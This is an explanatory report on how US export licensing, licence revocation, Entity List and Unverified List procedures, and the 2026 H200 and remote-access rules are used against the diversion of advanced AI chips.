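# Licence denial and loss of export privileges as tools against the diversion of advanced chips

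## How exports of advanced chips are controlled

Export controls are laws that let a government decide who abroad may receive certain goods. A seller of a controlled good must apply for a licence, and officials can refuse it. They can also bar a person from taking part in exports altogether, which US law calls a denial of export privileges. Since 2022 the United States has used licensing to keep advanced chips away from buyers in China and some other countries. An advanced chip here means a processor for AI work, or a server containing one, that is powerful enough to need an export licence for some destinations or buyers.

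Much of the difficulty is diversion, which means moving a chip to a buyer, place or use that the export rules or the licence do not allow. For example, a trader diverts chips by buying a server for a Malaysian data centre and shipping it to Shenzhen instead. The recipient is usually a restricted buyer, meaning a person or company that needs a licence to receive advanced chips because of its location, headquarters, ownership, intended use of the chips or presence on a government list of restricted parties.

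The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues export licences and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The EAR cover civilian goods that also have military or security uses, and their main legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. US law is the main example here because the United States has the most developed practice of denying advanced chips to buyers.

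BIS began the chip controls in October 2022. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) gave as the reason China's effort to modernise its military, partly by drawing on civilian technology. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the performance limits. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have sorted countries into three tiers, but the new administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). In January 2026 BIS softened its policy on sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, and in November 2026 it formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule, extended licence requirements to five more countries and restricted the remote use of chips. Policy has both tightened and loosened, and a sale that BIS would have presumed to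 refuse in 2025 could have a chance of approval in 2026.

### Why US law applies to a chip made in Taiwan

Nvidia designs its chips in California, but a Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of them, and a finished server may travel from Taiwan to Malaysia without entering the United States. The United States still claims authority over it. BIS's *Part 734*, which defines the scope of the EAR, gives several grounds for this. Everything inside the United States is subject to the EAR, as is every item of US origin anywhere in the world. A foreign-made product is subject to them if controlled American content makes up more than 25% of its value, or more than 10% if it is going to one of a few countries under the tightest restrictions. For some products, any amount of controlled American content is enough.

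The remaining ground, and the important one for chips, is the foreign direct product rule. It has several versions, each with a two-part test. The first part concerns how the product was made. It is met if the product comes directly from specified US technology or software, or if the plant that made it, or a major component of that plant such as a key machine, is itself a product of such technology. The second part concerns where the product is going or who will use it. For advanced chips this part excludes very little, since Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the version for advanced computing still applies to destinations worldwide. Leading chip plants in Taiwan depend on American machines and design software, so their advanced chips come under the EAR as soon as they are made.

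BIS enforced this reach in June 2026, when it imposed a penalty of about $36 million on the German company Robert Bosch over sensors and automotive software that went to Huawei. According to Miller & Chevalier, two German subsidiaries needed American licences to supply these goods because they had made them with equipment that counted as a direct product of US technology. The case fell under another version of the rule, aimed at Huawei, but the reasoning about plants and machines is the same.

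Moving work abroad does not necessarily remove a product from US jurisdiction. Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-making machines, moved assembly and testing of partly US-made equipment to South Korea and treated the finished machines as foreign-made. BIS regarded them as American, and in February 2026 the company agreed to pay about $252 million, twice the value of the transactions.

The controls also cover reexports and in-country transfers. BIS's *What is a reexport?* defines a reexport as a shipment from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within a single foreign country. Neither automatically needs a licence, because an item being "subject to the EAR" means only that BIS has jurisdiction over it. Whether a licence is needed depends on the item's classification, its final destination, and its end user and end use.

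A foreign reseller may have no office, staff or assets in the United States. BIS can fine such a firm, and can also bar it from receiving US exports. The export ban is likely the more serious threat to a business that depends on American hardware.

### Classifying a chip and measuring its power

Every listed item has an Export Control Classification Number. Advanced chips fall under 3A090, and computers and assemblies containing them fall under 4A090. Some servers are classified elsewhere for an unrelated reason, such as their encryption functions. In 2023, BIS added paragraphs marked ".z" to nine classifications so that the advanced-chip controls also cover these servers when they contain a controlled chip.

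The main measure of a chip's power is total processing performance, or TPP. The technical notes to 3A090 define it as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations (multiply two numbers, add a third), in trillions per second. The formula includes a factor of 2 because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. Multiplying the speed on a data sheet by the bit length therefore gives the same result.

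Nvidia's data sheet for the H200 lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips certain zeros in the data. The technical notes count only the speed without sparsity, which is half as high, so the calculation is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. At 16 bits the chip runs half as fast, and 989.5 × 16 is also 15,832. Multiplying by bit length keeps a chip from scoring higher merely because it does more, but less precise, operations per second. If the results differ, the highest one counts.

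A chip falls under paragraph a of 3A090, the stricter of the two main paragraphs, if its TPP is at least 4,800. The H200 has more than three times that, and BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) names it as an example of a chip with a TPP below 21,000. Paragraph a also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance density (TPP divided by the area of the silicon in square millimetres) is at least 5.92. This includes small, efficient chips that a buyer could combine in large numbers. Paragraph b covers a band of weaker chips below these limits.

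### Destinations and headquarters

The EAR sort countries into lettered groups, and a country can belong to several. Group D covers countries of concern, with D:1 for national security, D:4 for missile technology, and D:5 for countries under a US arms embargo. China, which for these purposes includes Hong Kong, is in D:5. The chip rules name Macau alongside D:5, although it is not in that group. Group E covers Cuba and the states that the United States designates as supporters of terrorism.

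Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to destinations in D:1, D:4 and D:5. Since 19 November 2026 they have also needed one for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) identifies as having a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt in these five countries if the supplier meets certain reporting requirements.

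A separate rule requires a licence, wherever the chips are going, if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau. The Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese firm is therefore restricted just as its parent is. This requirement dates from 2023. Exporters were unsure whether it still applied after the Diffusion Rule was abandoned, but BIS confirmed that it did, for chips in both paragraphs of 3A090 and the servers containing them (Holland & Knight, 2026).

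The two tests can give different results. In February 2026 BIS removed Cambodia from D:5 but left it in D:1. A shipment to Cambodia still needs a licence, but a Cambodian company buying for a site in Japan no longer meets the headquarters test.

### One server, from factory to resale

Suppose a Taiwanese manufacturer builds a server with eight H200 chips, and none of the companies handling it is American. The law requires whoever is about to move the server next to hold a licence.

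1. *Manufacturer to distributor.* The manufacturer ships the server from Taiwan to a distributor in Malaysia. This is a reexport, and the manufacturer needs a licence. Before November 2026 it would have needed none, unless the buyer was restricted for some other reason. Diversion can begin here with a false name on the order, if the distributor is buying for somebody it does not mention.

2. *Distributor to data centre.* The handover inside Malaysia is an in-country transfer. If the manufacturer's licence names the data centre as the final recipient, it can cover this leg too; otherwise the distributor must get its own. The distributor can divert the server by delivering it elsewhere while its paperwork shows the declared address.

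3. *Use in the data centre.* Here the server can stay in its rack while the customer changes. BIS had long taken the view that renting out computing power is not an export, as Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains, so a Chinese company could lawfully rent chips that it could not lawfully buy. Since November 2026 an operator needs a licence to provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters in D:5 or Macau, with an exception for commercial recommender systems. One eight-chip server amounts to 126,656 TPP, so it takes 95 of them to pass the limit. Staff can also simply remove the server and sell it.

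4. *Data centre to reseller, and onward.* When the operator sells the used server to a Malaysian reseller, the operator needs a licence for the transfer. If the reseller then sends it to China, that is a reexport, and the reseller needs one. It will probably not get it. BIS applies a presumption of denial, under which it refuses an application unless the applicant shows strong reasons to grant it. The softer policy of January 2026 is no help to the reseller, because BIS confined it to exports from the United States. A reseller set on the sale therefore has good reason not to ask.

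Licensing works best on the companies already under the most pressure to comply. The manufacturer at the start of this chain is a large company with lawyers and a continuing need for American technology. But chips can still be diverted after the first lawful delivery, and the reseller at the end of the chain may be a small trader who has never dealt with BIS.

A licence does not show where a server has gone. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, observes that the chip controls depend on the ability to verify users after the sale and to detect diversion through third countries, but do not provide it. BIS therefore has to get this information elsewhere before it can identify whom to refuse.

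### Four kinds of refusal

Officials who suspect a buyer or a seller can act in four ways. They can deny a licence application or withdraw a permission already given. They can put the buyer on the Entity List, which bars anyone from supplying specified items to the listed parties without a licence, as BIS has done with the data-centre company Megaspeed. Or they can issue a denial order, which takes away a person's export privileges. To prevent an imminent violation, BIS can issue a temporary denial order, which is short and renewable, without a prior hearing. The table draws on ECTI's *Understanding the Various Restricted Party Lists* (2022), a guide from a firm that trains exporters, for the terms of listings and denial orders.

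| Refusal | Whom it binds | What it forbids | How long it lasts | What officials must show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence denied | The applicant | The transaction in the application | No fixed term; the applicant may apply again | No wrongdoing; under a presumption of denial, the applicant has to make the case for approval |
| Licence or status withdrawn | The licence holder, or suppliers who relied on a buyer's approved status | Further shipments under that permission | Until BIS restores it or grants a new licence | No violation; BIS may revoke a licence without notice |
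| Buyer listed | Anyone who would supply the listed party | Supplying the items named in the listing without a licence; in most cases, everything subject to the EAR | Until the government removes or changes the listing | Reasonable cause to believe that the party is involved in activities contrary to US security or foreign policy |
| Privileges denied | The named person, and others who would supply or help that person | Taking part in exports, reexports or transfers of items subject to the EAR | Up to 10 years after a conviction; 180 days, renewable, for a temporary order; otherwise as the order states | A conviction under certain laws, a violation of the EAR, or, for a temporary order, an imminent violation |

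Denying a licence is the narrowest of these tools. It stops one transaction, and the buyer can try again through another seller or under another name. Withdrawing an existing permission has a wider effect when many suppliers have relied on it. At the end of 2025 BIS removed three Chinese facilities from its "validated end-user" programme, which lets approved sites receive certain goods without individual licences. Their suppliers then had to apply for licences where the rules required them.

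Placing a buyer on the Entity List binds every supplier, including those who have never heard of the original suspicion. But the list includes only foreign parties. To stop an American exporter that keeps selling to front companies, BIS needs a denial order, which can name both US and foreign persons and covers even goods that would otherwise need no licence. ECTI notes that BIS uses denial orders less often than listings.

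## Granting, refusing and withdrawing a licence

A company that needs a licence applies to BIS through an online system called SNAP-R. It gives the classification, number and value of the goods and explains what the buyer will do with them. It also names the purchaser, any intermediary who will handle the goods on the way, the "ultimate consignee" who takes delivery, and the end user. A Taiwanese manufacturer sending an eight-chip server to Malaysia would have to name both the distributor and the data centre that will run the server.

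BIS's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, the part of the EAR on licensing, limits a licence to the items, end uses and parties that the applicant described. If a distributor delivers a server to a company that the application did not describe, the licence does not cover the delivery.

### How officials review an application

After registering a complete application, BIS has nine days for an initial review. It can ask for missing information, correct the classification, approve the sale, give notice that it intends to refuse, or refer the case to other departments. Its officers consider the item, its use, the reliability of each party and any intelligence about them. If they doubt a buyer, they can request a pre-licence check, in which officials try to establish who the buyer is and whether the application is accurate. If the buyer or its government prevents the check, BIS takes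 that into account.

Pre-licence checks are rare. Officials completed 54 in fiscal year 2025, compared with 1,786 checks after shipment, according to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress*. BIS processed about 30,500 applications in calendar year 2025, or roughly 565 for every pre-licence check. Most decisions therefore rest on documents and what the government already knows.

The Departments of Defense, Energy and State may review any application, although each can leave certain types to BIS. Each has 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. A department that recommends denial must give its reasons and cite the statute and regulation that support them. If a department misses the deadline, BIS treats it as having no objection.

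When the departments disagree, the case goes to the Operating Committee, whose chair considers their recommendations and decides alone. A department that objects can appeal to two higher bodies in turn, which decide by vote, and finally to the President. A Senate-confirmed official must sign the first appeal, and the head of the department must sign the later ones. The table adds up the time limits for a case that reaches the President.

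| Stage | Who acts | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First look | BIS | 9 | 9 |
| Recommendations | Defense, Energy and State | 30 | 39 |
| Operating Committee | The committee's chair | 14 | 53 |
| First appeal | Objecting department | 5 | 58 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Majority vote | 11 | 69 |
| Second appeal | Objecting department | 5 | 74 |
| Export Administration Review Board | Majority vote, with the Commerce Secretary in the chair | 11 | 85 |
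| Appeal to the President | Objecting department | 5 | 90 |

The government must resolve every application, or refer it to the President, within 90 days. But this period can be paused while the applicant answers questions, while officials carry out a pre-licence check, or while another government decides whether to give assurances about the goods. An application can therefore lawfully take much longer than 90 days.

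The departments do not all see the same evidence. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office for Congress, says that BIS keeps its background reports on foreign companies on a classified site. Only a few staff at Defense and Energy can access the site, and Energy officials said they do not always know that a report exists. Officials sometimes recommend denial to start the dispute procedure, because BIS then shares the information it has. A recommendation to deny may therefore reflect only a department's need for that information.

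### Refusal, return or approval

BIS refuses a licence in two steps. The first is a notice of intent to deny, sent within five days of its decision, which sets out the legal basis and any changes to the deal that would make BIS reconsider. The notice also gives the specific reasons as far as national security and foreign policy allow, so an applicant may never learn what an intelligence report contained about its customer.

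The applicant has 20 days to reply. The denial becomes final unless BIS tells the applicant by the 45th day after the notice that the decision has changed. The applicant then has another 45 days to appeal under part 756 of the EAR to the Under Secretary of Commerce who runs BIS, whose decision is final within the department. The denial normally stays in force during the appeal. Appeals must be hard to win, because the appellant is asking the head of an agency to overrule the agency's own staff.

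BIS can also return an application without action, for example because the applicant has not corrected a serious deficiency. A return implies nothing about the buyer, and the applicant may try again, but BIS treats the second attempt as a new application and restarts the review period. If the customer will not wait, the seller may lose the deal, as it would after a denial.

An approved licence normally lasts four years and limits the quantity and value of the goods. Many licences carry conditions, such as a duty to report on deliveries or a ban on passing the goods to certain users. The licence holder must inform the parties bound by these conditions in writing, and may not transfer the licence to another company unless BIS agrees.

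Defense officials told GAO that BIS had removed conditions from seven licences after the Operating Committee had agreed to them. The officials found out only when they looked up the old licences as precedents for new ones. BIS acknowledged removing conditions in five of the cases, and explained that the conditions repeated the exporter's own assurances or did not fit the transaction. BIS said that it had agreed in 2023 to take disagreements about conditions back to the other departments.

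### How often BIS refuses, and how long it takes

BIS rarely denies an application outright. In fiscal year 2023 it denied 2% of 37,943 applications, according to Marine Link, a shipping news site, and approved 85%, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* (2026). It presumably returned the remaining 13%, or nearly 5,000 applications, without action. These totals are a poor guide to how BIS treats applications to sell advanced chips to doubtful customers, because they cover every kind of good that BIS licenses, including firearms, and most of the buyers probably raised no concerns.

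From 2018 to 2023, according to National Law Review (2024), BIS and the other departments reviewed 3,934 licence applications involving Chinese companies on the Entity List and approved 2,641, or 67%. By value, they approved only $335 billion out of $880 billion, or 38%. The average unsuccessful application was worth about $420 million, more than three times as much as the average successful one. Most of this value came from 2021, however. BIS (2024) put the value of that year's applications at nearly $560 billion, of which it approved $222 billion. Exporters may also have shipped less than their licences allowed.

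BIS has since become much stricter with listed companies. It told Congress that it granted them only 16 new licences between April and December 2025, or fewer than two a month, mostly for special situations such as winding down a business. Under the Biden administration it had granted more than 2,100, or about 44 a month. BIS chose these figures to contrast its present leadership with the last one, and part of the fall may be due to exporters who stopped applying.

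The average waiting time rose from 38 days in fiscal year 2023 to 60 days in calendar year 2024 and 62 days in 2025, when a 43-day government shutdown slowed the work. Applications fell over the same period, so volume does not explain the increase. Staffing was already tight. Applications rose by 53% between 2013 and 2023, while the branch of BIS that handles licensing had 217 positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024.

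Technology exporters describe longer waits than the official average. Members of the Semiconductor Industry Association waited an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025 for licences to supply allies such as Canada and Japan, Transport Topics reports. Early that year, licensing officers were told to suspend all processing for a time. In a survey for *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, 56% of respondents put their average wait at more than 180 days. Only 31 exporters gave substantive answers, and companies with a grievance are probably more likely to respond to such a survey. But the official average covers only completed cases, so it may understate how long exporters wait.

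### The January 2026 rule: selling the H200 to China

Under the EAR, the policy for reviewing a licence application depends on the kind of sale. On 15 January 2026, BIS moved exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, in which officials presume neither approval nor denial.

To qualify, a chip must already be on sale in the United States and have a TPP below 21,000. Its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it exchanges data with its memory, must be below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Bandwidth matters because a chip running a large AI model often spends more time waiting for data than calculating. According to the manufacturers' data sheets, the H200 is well within both limits, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800. AMD's MI325X, which BIS also names as an example, is only just within them, at about 20,900 and 6,000.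 Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds both, at 36,000 and about 8,000.

The exporter must also certify that sales to China will not delay orders from US customers or take factory capacity away from them. Exports of a model to China and Macau, measured in total TPP, may not exceed 50% of what US customers have received since the model first went on sale. If US customers had received 600,000 H200s, for instance, at most 300,000 could go to China and Macau. The cap stops rising once US customers move to a newer chip and no longer buy the old one.

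Several conditions concern misuse. The chips may not go to military users or weapons programmes. The recipient must describe how it screens customers, and the exporter must describe the site's physical security. The exporter must also give BIS a list of any remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose parent companies are headquartered there. A recipient that rents out computing power may not pass model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) to users not listed in the application, unless BIS agrees.

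Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent American laboratory must test the chips, though it may test only a sample from each batch. The test can confirm that a shipment contains H200s and nothing faster, but not where the chips will be six months later. To assess that, BIS relies mainly on the recipient's own account of its customers and security, although it has promised to check the certifications routinely.

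The new policy keeps the presumption of denial for suppliers of Chinese-owned companies in third countries. Because it covers only exports from the United States, every H200 lawfully sold to China should pass through a laboratory in the United States. Investigators therefore have good reason to be suspicious of an H200 that reached China directly from Southeast Asia.

BIS expected the change to bring only about 100 more applications a year, but one application can cover thousands of chips. Under case-by-case review, BIS can still refuse an exporter that meets every condition.

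### The November 2026 rule: new destinations and rented computing power

BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the interim final rule of November 2026. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen BIS issue a rule it had not written.

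Under the new licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, a supplier must name the recipient and the end use before shipping the chips. Without the requirement, BIS might learn of a sale only after something had gone wrong. Stan notes that suppliers must report exempt sales to American-owned companies every month. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries to the list. Commerce also threatens import restrictions and tighter export rules against countries that tolerate evasion.

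The control on data centres deals with rented chips by regulating the hardware. It mostly leaves alone BIS's view that renting out computing power is not an export, which *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* traces to a 2009 opinion. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that exceeds the limit of 12 million TPP for customers headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. "Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier cannot protect itself by declining to ask.

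Dividing the threshold by a chip's TPP gives the number of chips that an operator can rent out before it needs a licence:

- *H200:* 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96, so the 758th chip crosses the line.
- *B200:* 12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 = 333.3, so the 334th chip crosses it.

Large AI data centres hold tens of thousands of such chips. A Chinese start-up can still rent enough to run a modest service or train a small model, but training a leading model requires far more than the threshold allows.

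The limit applies to the combined computing power of "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describe as sites with network connections that let them share work and data as a single whole. If an operator rents 500 H200s to a Chinese company in Johor and another 300 at a linked site in Singapore, the total is 12.7 million TPP and the operator needs a licence. Unconnected sites count separately, which leaves room for evasion, but a customer that spreads its chips across them will find it harder to train one large model.

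Officials review these data-centre applications case by case. If the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company wants to buy 1,000 H200s, its supplier faces a presumption of denial, but if the subsidiary rents the same chips from a Malaysian operator, the operator's supplier gets a case-by-case review. The new control therefore treats renting more leniently than buying, although BIS calls it "a logical extension of existing controls". There is some sense in the leniency, because cutting off a tenant is easier than recovering chips that have been sold.

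Under the rule, a foreign plant that makes an advanced logic chip must also presume that the chip falls under 3A090.a unless it has particular evidence to the contrary. The plant has fewer ways to rebut this presumption when the chip's designer is in a country that faces a licence requirement. Without this change, a Chinese designer might have ordered its own AI chips from a foreign plant through a company in a third country.

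### Withdrawing a permission

BIS can revoke or suspend all or part of any licence without notice. If the goods are already on a ship, it can order the carrier to unload them at the next port or bring them back. BIS revoked eight licences involving Huawei in the first half of 2024, according to National Law Review.

Revoking a licence affects only future exports. A data centre that received its chips lawfully can keep using them, although it still needs permission to resell them if the rules require a licence for the new buyer. Replacement chips, however, are controlled in the same way as new ones, and some software and technical help may also need a licence. If the revoked licence covered them, the supplier has to apply again. Chips regularly fail in a large cluster, so its capacity will shrink if the supplier's applications are refused.

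If an applicant obtained a licence with a false statement, the licence counts as void from the day BIS issued it, so every shipment under it went out without a licence. An ordinary revocation would leave those earlier shipments unaffected. General Prohibition 10 of the EAR also forbids anyone who knows of a violation to sell, move, store, use, finance or service the goods concerned. An engineer who learns that a customer's servers arrived under a false name therefore cannot lawfully repair them.

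Licence exceptions in the EAR let anyone who meets their terms make some exports without applying for a licence. BIS can withdraw these exceptions without notice too. The November rule abolished several that the Diffusion Rule had created, but kept one for the manufacture of advanced chips. Losing an exception does not make earlier deliveries unlawful, but the supplier needs a licence or another exception for the next one. Loosening the rules can affect earlier deliveries more, because when goods no longer need an individual licence, the conditions on earlier licences for the same kind of goods usually lapse, which frees the buyers who had agreed to them.

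BIS can also tell a company by letter that certain sales now need a licence. Nvidia received such a notice in April 2025 about the H20, a weaker chip that it had designed to fit within the limits on sales to China. The company warned investors that it expected charges of up to $5.5 billion, mainly for stock and purchase commitments. A letter takes effect at once, and BIS does not have to publish it or wait for a new regulation. But it binds only the company that receives it, so a distributor with the same chips in its warehouse may carry on selling until BIS writes to it as well or changes the rules for everyone. A letter also does not recall chips that customers already own.

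Miller & Chevalier report that the three Chinese facilities that lost their validated end-user status at the end of 2025 were memory-chip plants: Samsung's in Xi'an, SK Hynix's in Wuxi, and one in Dalian that SK Hynix had bought from Intel. BIS had announced the removals in September. The plants had used their status to import chip-making equipment and did not buy advanced chips, but the case shows what happens to a site that already has its hardware.

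The plants kept their machines, but they needed a constant supply of spare parts and materials, which now required licences. BIS said it would license what the plants needed to keep running, but not expansion or upgrades. It told Congress in its annual report that the plants' capacity and level of technology were now under control. BIS replaced a general permission with narrower ones, which gave it a continuing say in how the plants develop without shutting them down. It also gave the plants about four months' notice, which it would be unlikely to give a buyer it suspected of diversion.

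Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers when the November rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those without one by then risk "future export restrictions". They would keep their chips but might be unable to buy the next generation, which could be a heavy loss because hardware dates quickly. An operator that plans to leave the business anyway has less to lose from this. Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's claims about the legal status of these older deployments contestable, so operators may challenge them.

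The 90 days apply only to services that existed before the rule. If a data centre later starts to serve Chinese customers above the threshold, its owner or operator needs a licence for that change of use, even if they had no part in the original import. This may be difficult to enforce because a change of tenant involves no shipment or customs declaration, so BIS may have to learn of it from the operator or from someone who knows the business.

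### Do smugglers care about licences?

One objection to stricter review is that it mostly burdens honest companies, because smugglers never apply for licences. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to divert $2.5 billion of servers to China through front companies in Southeast Asia. If the charges are true, licensing officers had no chance to refuse those sales, because nobody named the real buyer on an application.

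But smuggled servers first have to be bought from a manufacturer or a large distributor, and those companies do apply for licences. A licence requirement for that sale makes the supplier find out who the customer is and put the answer in writing. The supplier must keep its records, normally for five years, and investigators can consult them if the chips turn up somewhere else. A supplier that sells without a required licence commits a violation even if nobody can prove where the chips went. Before November 2026, prosecutors dealing with a sale to an ordinary Malaysian company had to show that the supplier knew or had reason to know of the onward shipment, but now the absence of a licence can be enough.

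How much this helps depends on whether officials can recognise a bad application, and the evidence on that is mixed. Commerce's inspector general judged that licensing officers had done enough to reduce the risk of wrongly approving exports to China (OIG, 2024). The audit covered fiscal years 2018 to 2022, when BIS decided 24,048 applications for China. That is reassuring about applications that name China as the destination, but a diverter would name another country, such as Malaysia. What could reveal the diversion is the identity of the company, which may have existed for only a few months. With 54 pre-licence checks in a year, BIS will visit few such companies before it decides.

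Licensing is therefore likely to work best on suppliers that would prefer not to ask about their customers, because they must now describe the customer to BIS before making the sale. A front company with a real address and a plausible business plan may still get a licence and receive the chips, but BIS can then start its investigation with the company named on the licence if the servers go missing.

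## Putting a buyer on the Entity List

If officials distrust a buyer, and not just one of its orders, they can put it on the Entity List. Every supplier then needs a licence to send the buyer the items named in its entry.

### Who decides

The End-User Review Committee decides who goes on the list. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, the Commerce Department chairs the committee, whose other members come from State, Defense, Energy and, "where appropriate", the Treasury. Any member department may propose a company to the chair, who circulates the proposal to the others. The committee must vote within 30 days of circulation unless all members agree to wait.

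Adding a company takes a majority vote, which means three votes when all five departments take part. Removing a company or changing its entry takes a unanimous vote, so any one department can block it. If only the four regular members vote and they split evenly, the case goes to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, which also hears disputes over licences. A department that loses a vote can appeal to the same committee, then to the Export Administration Review Board and finally to the President. The committee and the board decide by majority, so one department cannot block a removal indefinitely if another is willing to appeal.

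The committee usually also decides which items the listing covers and how BIS will review licence applications. BIS then drafts the change to the regulations. The committee's decision counts as approval by every department, including any that voted against it, so the draft does not go through the usual review by other agencies.

### What officials have to show

BIS sets out the legal test in *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities*. The committee needs reasonable cause to believe, based on "specific and articulable facts", that a company has been involved, is involved, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. Officials do not have to prove a violation or show that any chips have been diverted.

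The regulation gives five examples of such activities. Three concern terrorism and weapons. Another is obstructing an end-use check, a visit by officials to confirm that an exported item is where it should be and is being used as declared. The last example is the broadest and the most useful against diversion. It covers conduct that poses a risk of violating the EAR, if the committee believes that reviewing the company's purchases in advance would help prevent violations.

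Suppose a four-month-old Malaysian company orders forty AI servers, gives a rented desk as its business address and shares a director with a trader in Shenzhen. None of this is illegal, but together these facts might well give the committee reasonable cause to see a significant risk. A prosecutor would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that particular people had knowingly broken the law. The committee can therefore act much earlier than a court, and it will sometimes list a company that would never have diverted anything.

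BIS can also list an address without naming a company, for instance when several listed companies use the same premises or when it does not know the name of the company there. Anyone supplying a business at that address then needs a licence. This helps against traders who set up one shell company after another in the same office, but it also affects honest tenants. BIS may remove the address if, for example, the landlord begins to screen clients properly.

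### Publication, and goods already on the way

BIS gives a company no formal warning before adding it to the Entity List. BIS explains in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) that, under the Export Control Reform Act, it can make such changes in a final rule without first publishing a proposal or inviting comments. Advance notice would give a diverter time to stockpile chips.

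Listing rules often make an allowance for goods in transit. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Entity List Export Restrictions Modified* describes a case in which goods aboard a carrier on 27 February under an actual order could continue to their destination without a licence until 28 March. The allowance protects a shipper who acted lawfully when the goods left. A suspect buyer may therefore receive one last delivery, though it cannot use the month to place new orders.

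BIS has a faster option than a listing. Since September 2022 it has been able to tell individual suppliers that they need a licence to sell to a particular company, on the same "reasonable cause" standard but without going through the committee. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*, an official can give this notice orally, as long as written notice follows within two working days. BIS can use such notices against a suspected front for a listed company while the committee considers whether to list the front.

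### Getting off the list

A listed company may ask the committee in writing to remove it or change its entry. BIS added this right to the regulations in 2008, in the same rule that widened the grounds for listing. The departments vote on the request under the timetable for new proposals and must approve it unanimously. A department that disagrees with the result can take the case higher. The company has no such option, and it cannot appeal to the Under Secretary as a refused licence applicant can.

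To succeed, the company has to persuade the departments that it has stopped the activity and is unlikely to resume it, or that it no longer poses a significant risk. The second is probably harder to show. A company that BIS listed for a known violation can point to what it has changed, but one listed as a risk has to give assurances about its future conduct, perhaps without knowing which facts worried the committee.

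In November 2025, BIS took one Chinese company off the list after a "review of additional information", according to *Revisions to the Entity List* (2025). The committee reviews the whole list every year, so a company may come off without asking.

### The Unverified List and failed checks

Officials sometimes cannot complete an end-use check for reasons outside the buyer's control, such as when the buyer's government refuses to schedule the visit. BIS has explained that an uncompleted check may not be enough for an Entity List entry, particularly when the buyer did not cause the problem. The Unverified List is for companies whose reliability BIS has been unable to confirm.

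Under eCFR's *§ 744.15 Restrictions on exports, reexports and transfers (in-country)*, a company can go on the Unverified List if it cannot show what became of the goods, if officials cannot find the company or confirm that it exists, or if its government does not cooperate. Suppliers can then no longer use licence exceptions for sales to the company. Before a sale that needs no licence, they must get a signed statement in which the company declares the end use and final destination and agrees to cooperate with checks on any purchase from the last five years.

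Putting a company on the Unverified List adds little for advanced chips in places such as Malaysia, where most buyers now need a licence anyway and the signed statement therefore does not apply. But the listing warns suppliers about the company and can lead to the Entity List. A company that ruins a check by lying, stalling or refusing entry can go straight to the Entity List. If officials find 25 servers where the records show 40, a manager's failure to explain the gap is a ground for the Unverified List, while presenting forged delivery notes for the missing 15 is a ground for the Entity List.

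In October 2022 BIS set a timetable for cases in which a foreign government prevents a check on a company. If officials cannot carry out the check within 60 days of requesting it, BIS begins the process of adding the company to the Unverified List. If the check still has not taken place 60 days after that listing, BIS begins the process of adding the company to the Entity List. A request made on 1 March could put a company on the Unverified List at the end of April and before the End-User Review Committee at the end of June. Akin Gump point out that the company's suppliers and customers may not know of the request, which would leave them little time to adjust.

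The first results came in December 2022, when BIS moved nine Russian companies to the Entity List because Russia had kept preventing checks. Thompson Hine's *BIS Places More Russian Companies on Entity List* (2022) reports that BIS imposed a policy of denial on them for everything subject to the EAR. On the same day, BIS removed 25 Chinese companies from its restricted-party lists after successful checks (BIS 2022). The threat of listing seems to have worked on China, which still wanted American goods for its companies. Russia was already under heavy sanctions and had less to gain by cooperating.

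### Earlier listings of chip companies

BIS had listed many companies connected with advanced chips before it reached Megaspeed. In December 2022, it added 36 entities in China and Japan, including Yangtze Memory Technologies, China's leading maker of memory chips. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Restrictions Imposed on 36 Entities*, BIS listed most of them for acquiring or trying to acquire American goods in support of China's military modernisation. Many developed, made or sold AI chips and either were government organisations or had close ties to them.

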